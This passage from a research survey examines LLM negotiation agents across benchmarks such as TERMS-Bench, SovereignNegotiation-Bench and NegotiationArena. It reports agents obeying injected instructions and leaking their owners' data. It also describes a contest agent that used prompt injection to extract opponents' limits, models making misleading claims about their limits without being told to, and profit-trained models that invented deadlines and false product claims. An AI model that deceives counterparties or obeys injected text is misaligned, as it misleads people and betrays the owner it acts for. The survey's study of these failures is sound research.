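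Self-bidding, in which a player raises its own bid when nobody has bid against it, is a less convincing example of failure. Müller and Müller list it among the errors that weaker models make and the programs avoid, and DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds. But self-bids made up between 59% and 67% of the programs' bids, compared with 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A lone bidder could keep raising because an auction ended only when all bidders passed in the same round. Elsewhere in the paper, Müller and Müller caution that the rate can't be used to distinguish mistakes from deliberate escalation.

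Successful players also got more points for each coin they spent. Gemini 3 Flash had a median of 1.77 points per coin, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 0.23. This relationship is partly built in, because the final score is the numerator of the ratio. The timing of bids is a more independent sign of planning. Gemini 3 Flash's bids averaged 0.26 times a set's value early in the game and 2.49 times late in the game, when a single card could complete a set and raise the multiplier. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid about 2.1 times the value throughout and finished last. Timing alone was not enough, since DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.4 Nano also bid much more towards the end but had not controlled their spending and completed fewer sets.

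## Tests against scripted counterparties

When two models negotiate, a poor result may come from either of them, as with the Yale sellers' losses to o3. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the second model with a program. Their test, TERMS-Bench, gives the program a hidden limit and fixed rules. Every model faces the same program in the same situations, so differences in the results come from the models. The researchers can also calculate how well the best possible strategy would have done. According to the project's website, the scores need no human or model judge. *PrefBench* (2026) applies the same idea to personalised pricing, with a simulated buyer whose patience and willingness to pay are hidden from the selling model.

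### A counterparty made of formulas

The tested model bargains as buyer or seller over one price for up to ten rounds, on a scale that can be read as $0 to $100. Its counterparty has three hidden traits: a reservation price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The model receives only prices and messages, and it outputs an estimate of all three traits with each move.

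The negotiations fall into three equal groups. In the first, a bargaining zone exists. The second uses the same zones but puts the counterparty under more urgency, and the third consists of no-deal cases.

The program never accepts a price beyond its own limit. Within the limit, its chance of accepting is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where

g = 6 × (its gain ÷ price range) + urgency − 2 × (1 − √(round ÷ 10)) + adjustments for the model's recent concessions

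Suppose the bicycle seller with a $60 limit faces a neutral buyer with an $80 limit and an urgency of 0.5. If she opens at $70, g is −0.27 and the buyer accepts with a probability of 43%. If she opens at $78, the probability is 32%. The higher ask nearly doubles her gain from a sale but lowers the chance of acceptance by only 11 percentage points, so the program rewards asks just below its limit. In the last round, a rational buyer would accept any price below $80, but the program rejects $70 a quarter of the time.

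If the program doesn't accept, it usually makes a counteroffer that covers part of the distance between its last offer and its limit. The neutral buyer covers about 26% of that distance, or less if the seller has been conceding quickly. From the fifth round on, the program may also leave if the model's price is still beyond its limit. If the ask is $10 too high, the chance of leaving rises from 18% in round five to 50% in round ten. GPT-5.2 then puts the chosen move into words but cannot change it.

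### Six kinds of counterparty

Zhang and colleagues vary the program's settings to create six families of counterparty. The model is not told which one it faces.

| Family | Reaction to the model's concessions | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mild | Reflect its stance |
| Taciturn | Mild | Always neutral |
| Expressive | Strong | Reflect its stance |
| Strategic | Strong | Always neutral |
| Stochastic | Moderate, with erratic prices | Only loosely related to its stance |
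| Adversarial | Harshest | Always tense and pressing |

Candid and Taciturn counterparties set prices by the same rules, so a model that does worse against Taciturn ones has been relying on the wording of messages. If it does worse against Candid ones, the wording has misled it. Candid and Expressive counterparties differ only in their prices. Worse results against Expressive counterparties than against Candid ones suggest that the model mistakes reactions to its own moves for fixed traits of the other side.

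Adversarial counterparties are aggressive 80% of the time, compared with a third of the time in the other families, and they punish concessions. An aggressive buyer with an urgency of 0.5 covers 16% of the distance to its limit if the seller holds her price. If her recent concessions average $10, a Candid buyer of this type still covers 6%, but an Adversarial one changes its offer only by small random amounts.

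Standing firm also makes the buyer less likely to accept, because the program treats any concession smaller than $10 as rigid. Suppose the seller reaches $70 in round four against an aggressive Adversarial buyer with an $80 limit. The buyer accepts with a probability of 53% if she came down in steps of $10, but 28% if she came down in steps of $5. The typical bargaining zone is only about $25 wide, so a $5 step is hardly stubborn. Part of this family's difficulty therefore comes from where the researchers set the threshold.

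### High deal rates, unequal shares

The main score, surplus efficiency, is a model's average share of the surplus over all feasible negotiations, counting failed ones as zero. It equals the deal rate times the average surplus share per deal. A model that closes 90% of feasible negotiations and takes half of the surplus on average scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the same as a model that closes 60% and takes three quarters.

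Belief error is the average of the model's errors in estimating the counterparty's limit, urgency and stance, and is zero when the estimates are perfect. A breach means the model offered or accepted a price beyond its own limit. Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations, 100 for every combination of family and group. All but GPT-4o-mini used their highest reasoning setting. The three baselines are simple programs that ignore the messages and concede a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with every offer.

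| Negotiator | Surplus efficiency | Deal rate | Surplus share per deal | Belief error | Negotiations with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% | 0.222 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% | 0.218 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 67.2% | 0.229 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 99.8% | 64.1% | 0.260 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 64.1% | 0.271 | 0 |
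| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8% | 97.5% | 63.3% | 0.228 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% | 0.228 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4% | 98.2% | 61.4% | 0.237 | 37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 60.6% | 0.212 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.7% | 97.1% | 61.4% | 0.236 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 53.5% | 0.242 | 0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% | 0.247 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% | 0.251 | 0 |
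| Baseline, 30% per offer | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% | – | 0 |
| Baseline, 10% per offer | 29.0% | 94.5% | 30.7% | – | 0 |
| Baseline, 1% per offer | 27.3% | 92.2% | 29.6% | – | 0 |

Twelve of the models closed at least 95% of the feasible negotiations, so the deal rate hardly separates them. Doubao closed the most deals but finished twelfth because it settled for about half of the surplus. Surplus efficiency has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the order from DeepSeek to Kimi could easily change.

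These twelve also beat the best baseline by 13 points or more. Between 68% and 81% of their deals closed when the program accepted their offer, whereas the slowest baseline almost always accepted the program's. In one negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 was the seller, with a minimum price of $49.60, and the buyer could pay up to $82.60. It asked for $88, then $83, and sold at $79, taking 89% of the surplus.

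GPT-4o-mini did worse than all three baselines because it gave up too soon. It walked away from 574 of its 1,200 feasible negotiations. In one, it could accept as little as $30.90 and the buyer could pay up to $51.60, but it asked for $90 and quit after a single counteroffer.

Zhang and colleagues score one of their own examples wrongly. They describe GPT-5.4 as an "accepter" that drifts towards the other side's number, and illustrate this with a sale in which its limit was $17.80 and the buyer's was $29.70. GPT-5.4 sold at $29.72, and the paper puts its share of the surplus at about zero. Its average share was low, but in this sale it got the buyer's full limit and therefore all of the surplus.

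Twelve of the 13 models took a larger share as sellers than as buyers. The difference was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, at 13.6 points. In TERMS-Bench, unlike at Yale, buyers and sellers each open half of the negotiations, so the models themselves probably bargain harder when selling. However, Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that the position of the limits within the price range affects the difference.

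The counterparty's greater urgency in the second group of negotiations raised most models' surplus efficiency by up to about five points. But the baselines, which cannot detect urgency, also gained one to three points, because an urgent counterparty accepts sooner and concedes faster against any opponent. The gain is therefore weak evidence that models recognise and exploit time pressure.

### Limits in the no-deal cases

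In 7,800 no-deal cases, the models reached only one agreement, by Qwen3.6-Plus, so their discipline was almost perfect if judged by outcomes alone. Their offers were less disciplined. Qwen3.6-Plus breached its limit in 37 of its 600 no-deal cases, and in 36 of them it escaped a loss only because the price was beyond the program's limit too and the program refused it. Grok 4.20 breached its limit 27 times and GLM-5.1 24 times. All 100 breaches by the ten models with detailed results came in no-deal cases. These models showed a lapse in goal consistency by sometimes abandoning their limits when no deal was available.

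The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because each round the model receives its limit again, along with a calculation of what it would gain or lose by accepting the current offer. It never has to remember its limit through a long conversation or work out whether a price is acceptable.

When no deal was possible, most models failed to recognise this and leave. Claude Opus 4.6 ended the talks in 6% of these cases and Kimi K2.6 in 51%. In most of the remaining cases, the scripted counterparty left first. GPT-4o-mini left every time, but it also left nearly half of the negotiations where a deal was possible, so it evidently couldn't tell the two situations apart.

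The main test charges nothing for staying in a negotiation, so a model that keeps talking has not made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues also ran a variant in which each of seven models starts with $100 and pays $8 per negotiation plus $1 per round. Five models stayed solvent through all four of their 50-negotiation sessions and finished with average balances of $380 to $443. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in two of its four sessions.

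### What pressure costs

Most models earned less against the Adversarial family than against any other. The table compares surplus efficiency against this family with the average for the other five, for selected models and the baselines.

| Negotiator | Adversarial | Other five families |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 62.0% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.6% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.8% | 63.6% |
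| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 47.2% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.9% | 19.2% |
| Baseline, 30% per offer | 41.9% | 38.0% |
| Baseline, 10% per offer | 25.1% | 29.7% |
| Baseline, 1% per offer | 21.3% | 28.5% |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, the models with published figures lost between 6 and 11 points, or roughly an eighth of what they otherwise earned. The two baselines that concede slowly also earned less, while the one that concedes quickly did at least as well as elsewhere. None of the baselines reads messages, so the program's pricing rules alone can cause losses of this size, mainly for negotiators who concede in small steps.

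Zhang and colleagues removed the messages but left the rules unchanged to measure the effect of the wording. Grok 4.20's surplus efficiency against Adversarial counterparties rose by 6 points, but it also rose against other families. With messages, Grok did about 8 points worse against the Adversarial family than against the rest. Without them, it did about 6 points worse, though this figure is rough because it comes from only 40 negotiations per family. This suggests that most of the extra loss came from how the Adversarial counterparties bargained rather than how they worded their messages.

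Pressure led the models to accept worse prices, but it did not make them more likely to go past their limits and take a loss. Of the 100 breaches, 18 occurred against Adversarial counterparties, which is about the sixth one would expect if the family made no difference. Another 24 occurred against Expressive counterparties, whose messages are often friendly.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that informative messages hurt models in general. All 13 models earned less against the two families whose messages reflect their stance than against the two with neutral messages. The gaps ranged from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5. They conclude that warm messages make models concede too much and that tense ones make them brittle. But two of the baselines, which don't read the messages, show gaps of about 3 and 4 points. The 13 models' results are also not independent evidence, because each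 family had its own random set of limits and every negotiator faced the same sets. An unfavourable draw would have lowered all the results together.

Removing the messages, which is a fairer test than the comparison between families, raised the surplus share per deal by 4 points for both Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 gained 2 to 4 points in surplus efficiency. Messages do seem to worsen strong models' results, but by less than the comparison between families suggests.

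### Knowing and acting

The models learned little about the other side's stance. Zhang and colleagues score each estimate as half the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that gave each of the three stances a probability of one third would score 0.333. Of the ten models with detailed results, seven did worse than that, and the best, Grok 4.20, scored 0.324. Some of this error was unavoidable, since two families of counterparty send messages that reveal nothing about their stance. But the estimates also did not improve as talks went on, although the longest negotiations may be the ones where stance is hardest to infer.

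Models with more accurate estimates did not tend to earn more. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error but ranked ninth in surplus efficiency, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest belief error and ranked fifth.

To find out where the models lost money, Zhang and colleagues calculated an optimal policy. They worked backward from the last round, finding the best move in each round for each possible belief about the counterparty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 captured about 77% as much surplus as this policy, and GPT-4o-mini captured about 22%.

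Zhang and colleagues then compared three versions of the same model with the optimum. The first version estimates the counterparty's traits itself. The second receives, every round, the correct probabilities for those traits, given the counterparty's actions so far. The third receives the traits themselves. Suppose these versions gain $10, $11 and $14 on average, and the optimum gains $15. They would attribute $1 of the $5 shortfall to poor inference, $3 to uncertainty that remains after correct inference, and $1 to a failure to act optimally on full information. The shortfall for four models divides as follows:

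| Model | Poor inference | Remaining uncertainty | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The −31% means that Claude Opus 4.7 beat the "optimal" policy once it knew the counterparty's traits. Zhang and colleagues point out that the policy works with rounded values. Another, simpler reason is that the policy, as they describe it, uses only probabilities, so a model that knows the actual limit has better information.

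This changes how to read the middle column. When Claude Opus 4.7 received the correct probabilities, it had nearly the same information as the optimal policy, yet it closed only 1% of the shortfall. The rest looks like a failure to act well on those probabilities, though the paper classes it as uncertainty. However, one of the paper's tables describes the optimal policy as having full information. If that is right, part of the shortfall was unavoidable for any negotiator, and the figures are weaker evidence about the model.

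GPT-4o-mini clearly fails on either reading. In a further experiment, the researchers revealed the program's workings in stages to GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, with 720 negotiations at each stage. The results below show surplus efficiency without messages.

| What the model knew | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.8% | 20.1% |
| The program's formulas | 61.0% | 16.5% |
| Also the family, urgency and stance | 63.6% | 14.5% |
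| Also the counterparty's limit | 96.7% | 18.2% |

A seller who knows that the buyer can pay up to $80 only needs to ask for slightly less and wait. GPT-5 did essentially that. GPT-4o-mini took less than a fifth of the surplus, even though it reported the buyer's limit almost perfectly.

Knowing the limit added 33 points for GPT-5, compared with 8 for everything else combined. Softer information also helped little in the car negotiations of Cosentino and colleagues.

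Better instructions helped more than most of the extra information. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to rewrite GPT-5's strategic advice, and the model's average score on 1,800 new negotiations rose from 0.674 to 0.776. In a third of these negotiations no deal was feasible, and correctly walking away scored 1. If GPT-5 walked away from nearly all of those, its surplus efficiency in the feasible cases rose from about 51% to 66%. With the new advice, GPT-5 gave up some marginal deals and took more from the others.

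Zhang and colleagues stress that 62% of the distance to the optimum remained. But the 15-point gain is larger than the gap between first and tenth place in the main results. The ranking therefore reflects how these models bargain under one set of instructions, and the order could change if a company wrote better instructions.

### What the script leaves out

The optimum is the best reply to this program, and a strategy that does well against it may fail against a person. The program sometimes refuses a good final offer, penalises small concessions and accepts high asks almost as readily as moderate ones. The calculation may also be imprecise, because the paper lists steps of 50 for the hidden limit, which would leave very few possible values on a scale from 0 to 100.

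A version with real products uses the Amazon price histories that Xia and colleagues collected. The ranking of the 11 models tested stayed much the same, but the program is less realistic in one respect. The allowed price range is now that of a whole product category, and the typical bargaining zone covers only 1.3% of it. The acceptance formula divides the program's gain by the full range, so moving from one end of such a zone to the other changes the chance of acceptance by at most two percentage points. Most human buyers would respond much more strongly to the difference between paying $70 and $99.

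The model also cannot persuade the program, because the program's formulas contain prices, rounds and its own traits, but nothing that the model writes. A seller who explains that the bicycle has new brakes gets the same response as one who insults the buyer. The test therefore does not reward models for arguing well or for lying.

TERMS-Bench also allows offers to move only towards agreement, so a seller can hold or lower her price but never raise it. The instructions state this rule, and none of the ten models with detailed results broke it. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a model would raise its demands late in the talks, as GPT-5.1 did in the games of Erdogan and colleagues.

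Finally, the Adversarial family is adversarial only in its pricing and tone. Its messages press for a decision and sound irritated, but the program has no deceptive strategy. It doesn't invent a rival bidder, plead hardship, or claim that the seller's limit has changed.

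## Experiments with pressure and deception from the other side

Researchers measure how pressure affects a negotiator by keeping the bargaining task fixed, changing the other side's tactics, and comparing the results. If a model sells a bicycle for an average of $85 to ordinary buyers and $78 to buyers who plead poverty, the pleading costs the seller $7 on average.

There are four main kinds of tactic. A hard offer works through price alone, as when a buyer bids $40 for a bicycle and barely moves. An emotional appeal, such as begging or an insult, gives the seller no reason to think the bicycle is worth less. A false claim gives a made-up reason, such as a rival seller who charges $65. Prompt injection places an instruction in a message to the model, which may obey it because the model receives its owner's instructions and the other side's messages as one stream of text.

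A bargaining tactic can change both prices and wording. If a begging buyer also bids lower, the seller may lose money because of the bids rather than the begging. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) separates the two with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent acts for a simulated owner in 252 situations, such as a refund dispute or a medical bill. The agent faces each situation seven times against a scripted counterparty, which is cooperative once, bargains harder twice, and changes only its wording in the other four. The four wording changes are a pretext for requesting private information, a false deadline, an invented rule, and an injected instruction. In these versions the counterparty concedes on the same schedule as in the cooperative one, so any difference in the results comes from the wording and how the agent responds to it.

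Injected instructions were the most effective pressure on average across 17 open-weight models, though not for nine of them. Depending on the model, the agent obeyed in 5% to 57% of the negotiations with an injection, either by revealing a fact about its owner's identity or by accepting an offer that needed the owner's approval. Liu ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low, so they might resist better at higher settings.

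An agent can also cost its owner money by revealing the owner's limit, even if it never breaks that limit. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the available surplus in this test. When Liu added one sentence stating the agent's limit, it captured nothing, because the counterparty then offered exactly that amount and refused to move. The language models disclosed their limits in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Liu acknowledges that the scripted counterparty exploits such disclosures more aggressively than today's model opponents do, so the same disclosure would usually cost less against another model.

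### Begging, insults and first offers

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with emotional appeals in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*. Their platform, NegotiationArena, has three games. In the ultimatum game, one player holds $100, and both get nothing unless they agree on how to split it. In the exchange game, two players swap goods. One starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other starts with the reverse. The third game is the sale of an item that costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer.

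In the test of emotional appeals, an ordinary copy of GPT-4 always moved first and played against a second copy. The second copy was given no special instructions, told to fake desperation and beg, or told to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each pairing played each game 80 times. Bianchi and colleagues report that faking desperation could raise a player's payoff by 20%.

Insults were riskier. In the ultimatum game, an ordinary second player almost never got more than half of the money, while an insulting one got the larger share in 82% of the games that ended in an uneven split. Yet its average payoff stayed at about $49, because some talks collapsed and left it with nothing.

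GPT-4's response to begging is harder to justify than its response to insults. A desperate opponent has too much to lose by refusing, so a player who cares only about its own payoff should offer less, not more. An insulting opponent may walk away, leaving both players with nothing, so offering somewhat more to prevent that can be sensible. The instructions could have changed the second player's demands as well as its tone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of either effect came from tone alone.

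Bianchi and colleagues also found that GPT-4 made mistakes without any pressure. When the buyer's limit was about ten times the seller's cost, GPT-4 answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41% of trials, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. Its offers also tended towards the midpoint of the last two prices, a habit the other side can exploit by making extreme offers. Suppose the bicycle seller has asked $90 and always meets the buyer halfway. A bid of $50 brings her down to $70, but a bid of $20 brings her down to $55, below her $60 limit.

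In the standard ultimatum game, with one offer and one reply, GPT-4 accepted practically any positive amount, which is the rational choice in theory. When the researchers added an opening turn, it began to refuse unfair offers, even though the final choice was still between the offer and zero. GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its private reasoning during the standard version, so it had probably learned the textbook answer without learning when else it applies.

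In *The Illusion of Rationality* (December 2025), Ríos, Manrique and colleagues tested six newer models in NegotiationArena and concluded that anchoring, the pull of an early price on the final one, has persisted. The rank correlation between the seller's first price and the final price had been 0.72 for GPT-4. In 100 sales between copies of the same model, it was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

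The correlations between first and final prices are weaker evidence of anchoring than they appear, because Ríos and colleagues calculated them after rescaling both prices so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's limit. Suppose a seller always opens at $50 and always sells at $45. If the cost is $20 and the buyer's limit is $60, the rescaled prices are 0.75 and 0.63. If the cost is $40 and the limit is $80, they are 0.25 and 0.13. The rescaled prices move together even though the real prices stay the same, so a high correlation could arise without any anchoring. An experiment that set the first price at random would show whether it affects the final price.

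The example is realistic because the newer models' opening prices clustered at round numbers, especially $50, regardless of what the item had cost the seller. This second weakness doesn't depend on the rescaling. Every buyer in those games could pay at least $60, so a seller who opened at $50 gave up at least $10 before the haggling began. Hard offers also remained effective against weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro got $83 on average when it divided the $100 in the ultimatum game with GPT-4.1 mini.

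Ríos and colleagues did not repeat the begging and insults, so the 20% gain remains a result about a model from 2023. More recent evidence suggests that these tactics can still reduce what capable models earn. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), model buyers faced sellers that begged, insulted them or refused nearly every offer. Even GPT-5.4 with high reasoning earned almost nothing in one of these settings. Against insulting sellers, the best general-purpose models earned less than a third as much as a buyer trained to negotiate. Here too, a language model played the seller, so its persona may have changed its prices as well as its language.

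In the debt-collection talks of *EQ-Negotiator* (2025), larger models were generally better at countering debtors who cheated, played the victim or made threats. But small models given guidance on how to respond to emotions collected more than larger models without it from debtors who threatened or stonewalled.

### One difficult party among six

The target of pressure can always refuse a deal when there are only two negotiators, but in a larger group a deal may go ahead without one party's consent, so a manipulator can also turn the others against that party. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) tested this with six parties negotiating five issues in a project such as an airport. Each party had secret scores for every option and a minimum total score. The project's leader made the final proposal, which succeeded if it met the minimums of at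 least five parties, including the leader and the party that provided the budget. About 55 of the 720 possible deals met this condition.

Copies of GPT-4 played all six parties. In the basic game, all had instructions to compromise. In the greedy versions, one or two parties had instructions to maximise their own score while still seeking agreement. In the adversarial versions, one party tried to sabotage the talks by isolating another.

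| Uncooperative party | Successful negotiations |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| One greedy party that wanted limits on the project | 57% |
| Greedy project leader | 27% |
| Two greedy parties that stood to benefit from the project | 65% |
| Saboteur that chose its own victim | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues report 20 runs per experiment. With so few runs, a gap must be nearly 30 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance, so only the greedy leader clearly reduced the success rate. The games with a saboteur also had a stricter test of success. A deal had to satisfy all five other parties, whereas in the basic game any one party apart from the leader and the funder could be left dissatisfied. Some of the fall from 81% might therefore have occurred even if the saboteur had behaved well.

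When the saboteur was assigned a victim, that victim got a lower score in the final deal. The attack worked best when the saboteur wanted the same things as the leader and the funder. A saboteur without an assigned victim often proposed deals that most parties disliked, and the others tended to ignore it and follow the majority. The manipulation seems to have worked when it gave powerful parties a reason to do what already suited them.

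Greedy parties sometimes received more than their share in the final deal, at the expense of the leader or the others. The other parties had instructions to seek balance and accommodate everyone, so they were partly following instructions when they gave in, and doing so wasn't necessarily a failure of goal consistency. Proposing a deal below one's own minimum is a clearer failure. In the basic game, 1.4% of GPT-4's proposals and 19% of GPT-3.5's fell below the proposing party's minimum. GPT-3.5 also revealed its secret scores in a quarter of its public messages, though its instructions forbade this.

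### Misleading claims

In these group games, the greedy and hostile parties had instructions to behave that way. Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead looked for deception that nobody had requested. In their tests of five models, described above, one side sometimes knew both limits while the other knew only its own. A judge model, GPT-5.2, rated the informed side's honesty about its own limit in each conversation from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even against its own interest). It also rated the uninformed side's credulity from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting).

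Informed sides averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, which corresponds to claims that mislead without being strictly false. Uninformed sides averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, somewhat above the midpoint. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average honesty. In one negotiation over a cheap household product, where each side knew only its own limit, it played the seller and stated a minimum price about $1 above its true one. A second judge, GLM 5.2, also ranked Claude Opus 4.7 last. But it ranked some of the other models differently and gave the lowest score, for outright lying, more often, so the exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern.

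Hiding one's limit is normal in bargaining, and the sealed-offer game even requires rational players to shade their offers, so a low honesty score doesn't mean that a model bargained badly. A model's owner needs to know whether the other side's misleading claims cost money. They apparently didn't in this experiment, where the uninformed side got the better prices. When the researchers removed all messages and let two copies of GPT-5.2 exchange only prices, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half. If the informed seller's claims had been working, removing them should have helped the buyer. But the buyer could no longer send messages either, so losing its own arguments may explain the drop.

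Training models for profit can make them more dangerous. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward equal to its own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The trained seller's honesty rating fell by up to 0.72 points, although nothing in the reward favoured deception. With one training method, the average sale price was above the untrained buyer's limit.

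The buyer must have broken its own limit. Trades happen at the midpoint of the two sides' prices, so a buyer with a $2.50 limit can pay $2.60 only if it has bid $2.60 or more. In a sample conversation from a related training run, the trained seller's messages were as bland and pleasant as before, but its prices had risen past the buyer's limit. The messages may still have mattered, because the trained seller's deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5% when the researchers removed them in one of the information conditions. This buyer was a small model with its reasoning switched off, and a stronger model would probably have kept to its limit more often.

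Optimisation can also make messages more deceptive. In *EvoEmo* (2025), sellers whose emotional strategies were optimised for payoff learned to invent deadlines and make false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it.

### Warm and dominant agents

In the MIT competition mentioned earlier, which ran more than 180,000 negotiations, people chose the tactics. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 278 entrants, who each wrote plain-language instructions for a negotiating agent. The entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and the organisers then tested the instructions on a table sale the entrants had not seen. After feedback and five more days of practice, the entrants submitted final versions. Those agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract, and each met every other agent twice.

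The organisers scored the agents on how much value they claimed for themselves, how much they created jointly with the other side, how satisfied the other side was, and how few turns they needed. The opposing agents rated their own satisfaction. In a validation study, such ratings correlated at 0.58 with people's, so they are only a rough guide to how a human counterpart would feel.

GPT-4.5 rated every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and separately for dominance (assertiveness and firmness), so an agent could score high on both. Warmer agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents in the rental and employment negotiations. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but more of their talks failed. They still claimed more value overall in the chair sale.

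Warmth seems to have made opponents more likely to agree but no more generous. Dominance won concessions but drove some opponents away, much as insults did in NegotiationArena. Warm agents' lower earnings per deal may also be partly a selection effect. If they settled with stubborn opponents who walked away from everyone else, those deals would have lowered their average.

The organisers didn't assign warmth at random, so entrants who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it must keep negotiating even if the other treats it coldly.

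Some successful tactics would make little sense against a person. One of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. If an opponent then made a worse offer, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation author Chris Voss. It was in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction, which lowered its overall rank because the competition's rules counted satisfaction. A market without such ratings would reward the tactic, since a seller who never expects to meet the buyer again loses nothing by leaving the buyer's software dissatisfied.

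The agent that scored the most points in the rental and employment negotiations used a less hostile method. Its instructions made it work through its own goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining, and hide this reasoning from its opponent. Hiding the reasoning protects an agent that might otherwise reveal its limit in a public message. Opponents still gave this agent the second-highest satisfaction rating in the competition. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that they didn't test such tactics systematically, and the two agents differed from the rest in more than one way.

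A model can also exploit another's text processing by accident. In one ultimatum game that Bianchi and colleagues examined, GPT-4 offered an even split, and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible proposal. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but in the process raised its offer until it was giving away most of its money. An opponent could cause this kind of confusion on purpose.

### Holding an answer and holding a limit

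Outside bargaining, researchers have tested more directly whether models give way under repeated pressure. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine reasoning models 700 factual multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed up with eight challenges in random order. These included "Are you sure?", an insult, an emotional complaint, a claim that most people disagreed, a claim of expertise, and a suggested wrong answer.

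Eight of the nine models held their correct answers significantly better than GPT-4o, which lacks extended reasoning, on a score that penalises early lapses more than late ones. Only seven did better on the plain average over all eight challenges, because DeepSeek-R1 was correct 89.9% of the time and GPT-4o 91.3%. Claude 4.5 was the exception on both measures. It had the best first answers (94.9% correct) but fell to 86.3% under challenge. Reasoning may not have caused the general improvement, since most of the nine models were also newer than GPT-4o and differed from it in many other ways.

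These averages would understate the harm of wavering in bargaining. A model that abandons a correct answer in the third round of the quiz and returns to it in the fifth loses only two rounds, but a seller that accepts $55 for the bicycle in the third round has already sold it. How often a model never wavered is therefore more relevant, and it can be calculated from the counts that Li and colleagues give. GPT-5.1 kept 94% of its correct answers through all eight challenges, DeepSeek-R1 kept 60%, and Claude 4.5 kept 48%.

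But none of the quiz challenges contained any evidence, so every change from a correct answer was a mistake. In bargaining, what the other side says can be a good reason to change an offer. Suppose the bicycle seller is asking $80. The buyer would pay that if he had no alternative, but he claims he can get the same bicycle elsewhere for $70. If the seller holds at $80, she gains $20 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. If she drops to $70, she gains $10 either way. Lowering the price is therefore better if she thinks the claim is more likely true than false.

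A buyer has reason to make that claim whether or not it is true, so his word alone should rarely persuade her, though a link to the other listing might. Either way, her limit stays at $60.

The quiz result therefore applies, at most, to a model's limit, the one number in a negotiation that should stay fixed, as a correct answer should. Even then, a limit should be easier to hold than an answer, for two reasons. The model can read its limit in its instructions, but it has to work out the answer to a quiz question and may be unsure of it. The challenger in the quiz is also the user, whom the model has been trained to help, while in a negotiation the model knows that the other side wants its money. This would fit the results from TERMS-Bench, where adversarial counterparties got better prices from the models without making them breach their limits more often.

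The quiz results offer little evidence about which models will give way on offers. Li and colleagues found Claude 4.5 the least steady of nine models on the quiz, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the second-highest average profit as a seller among the six models that Ríos and colleagues tested. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues don't specify which version of Claude 4.5 they used, and Ríos and colleagues didn't put the sellers under deliberate pressure. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge against every model in the quiz, while claiming expertise was among the least effective. This suggests that a bargaining model may be vulnerable to the specific numbers the other side proposes in almost every message.

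## Comparisons with human negotiators

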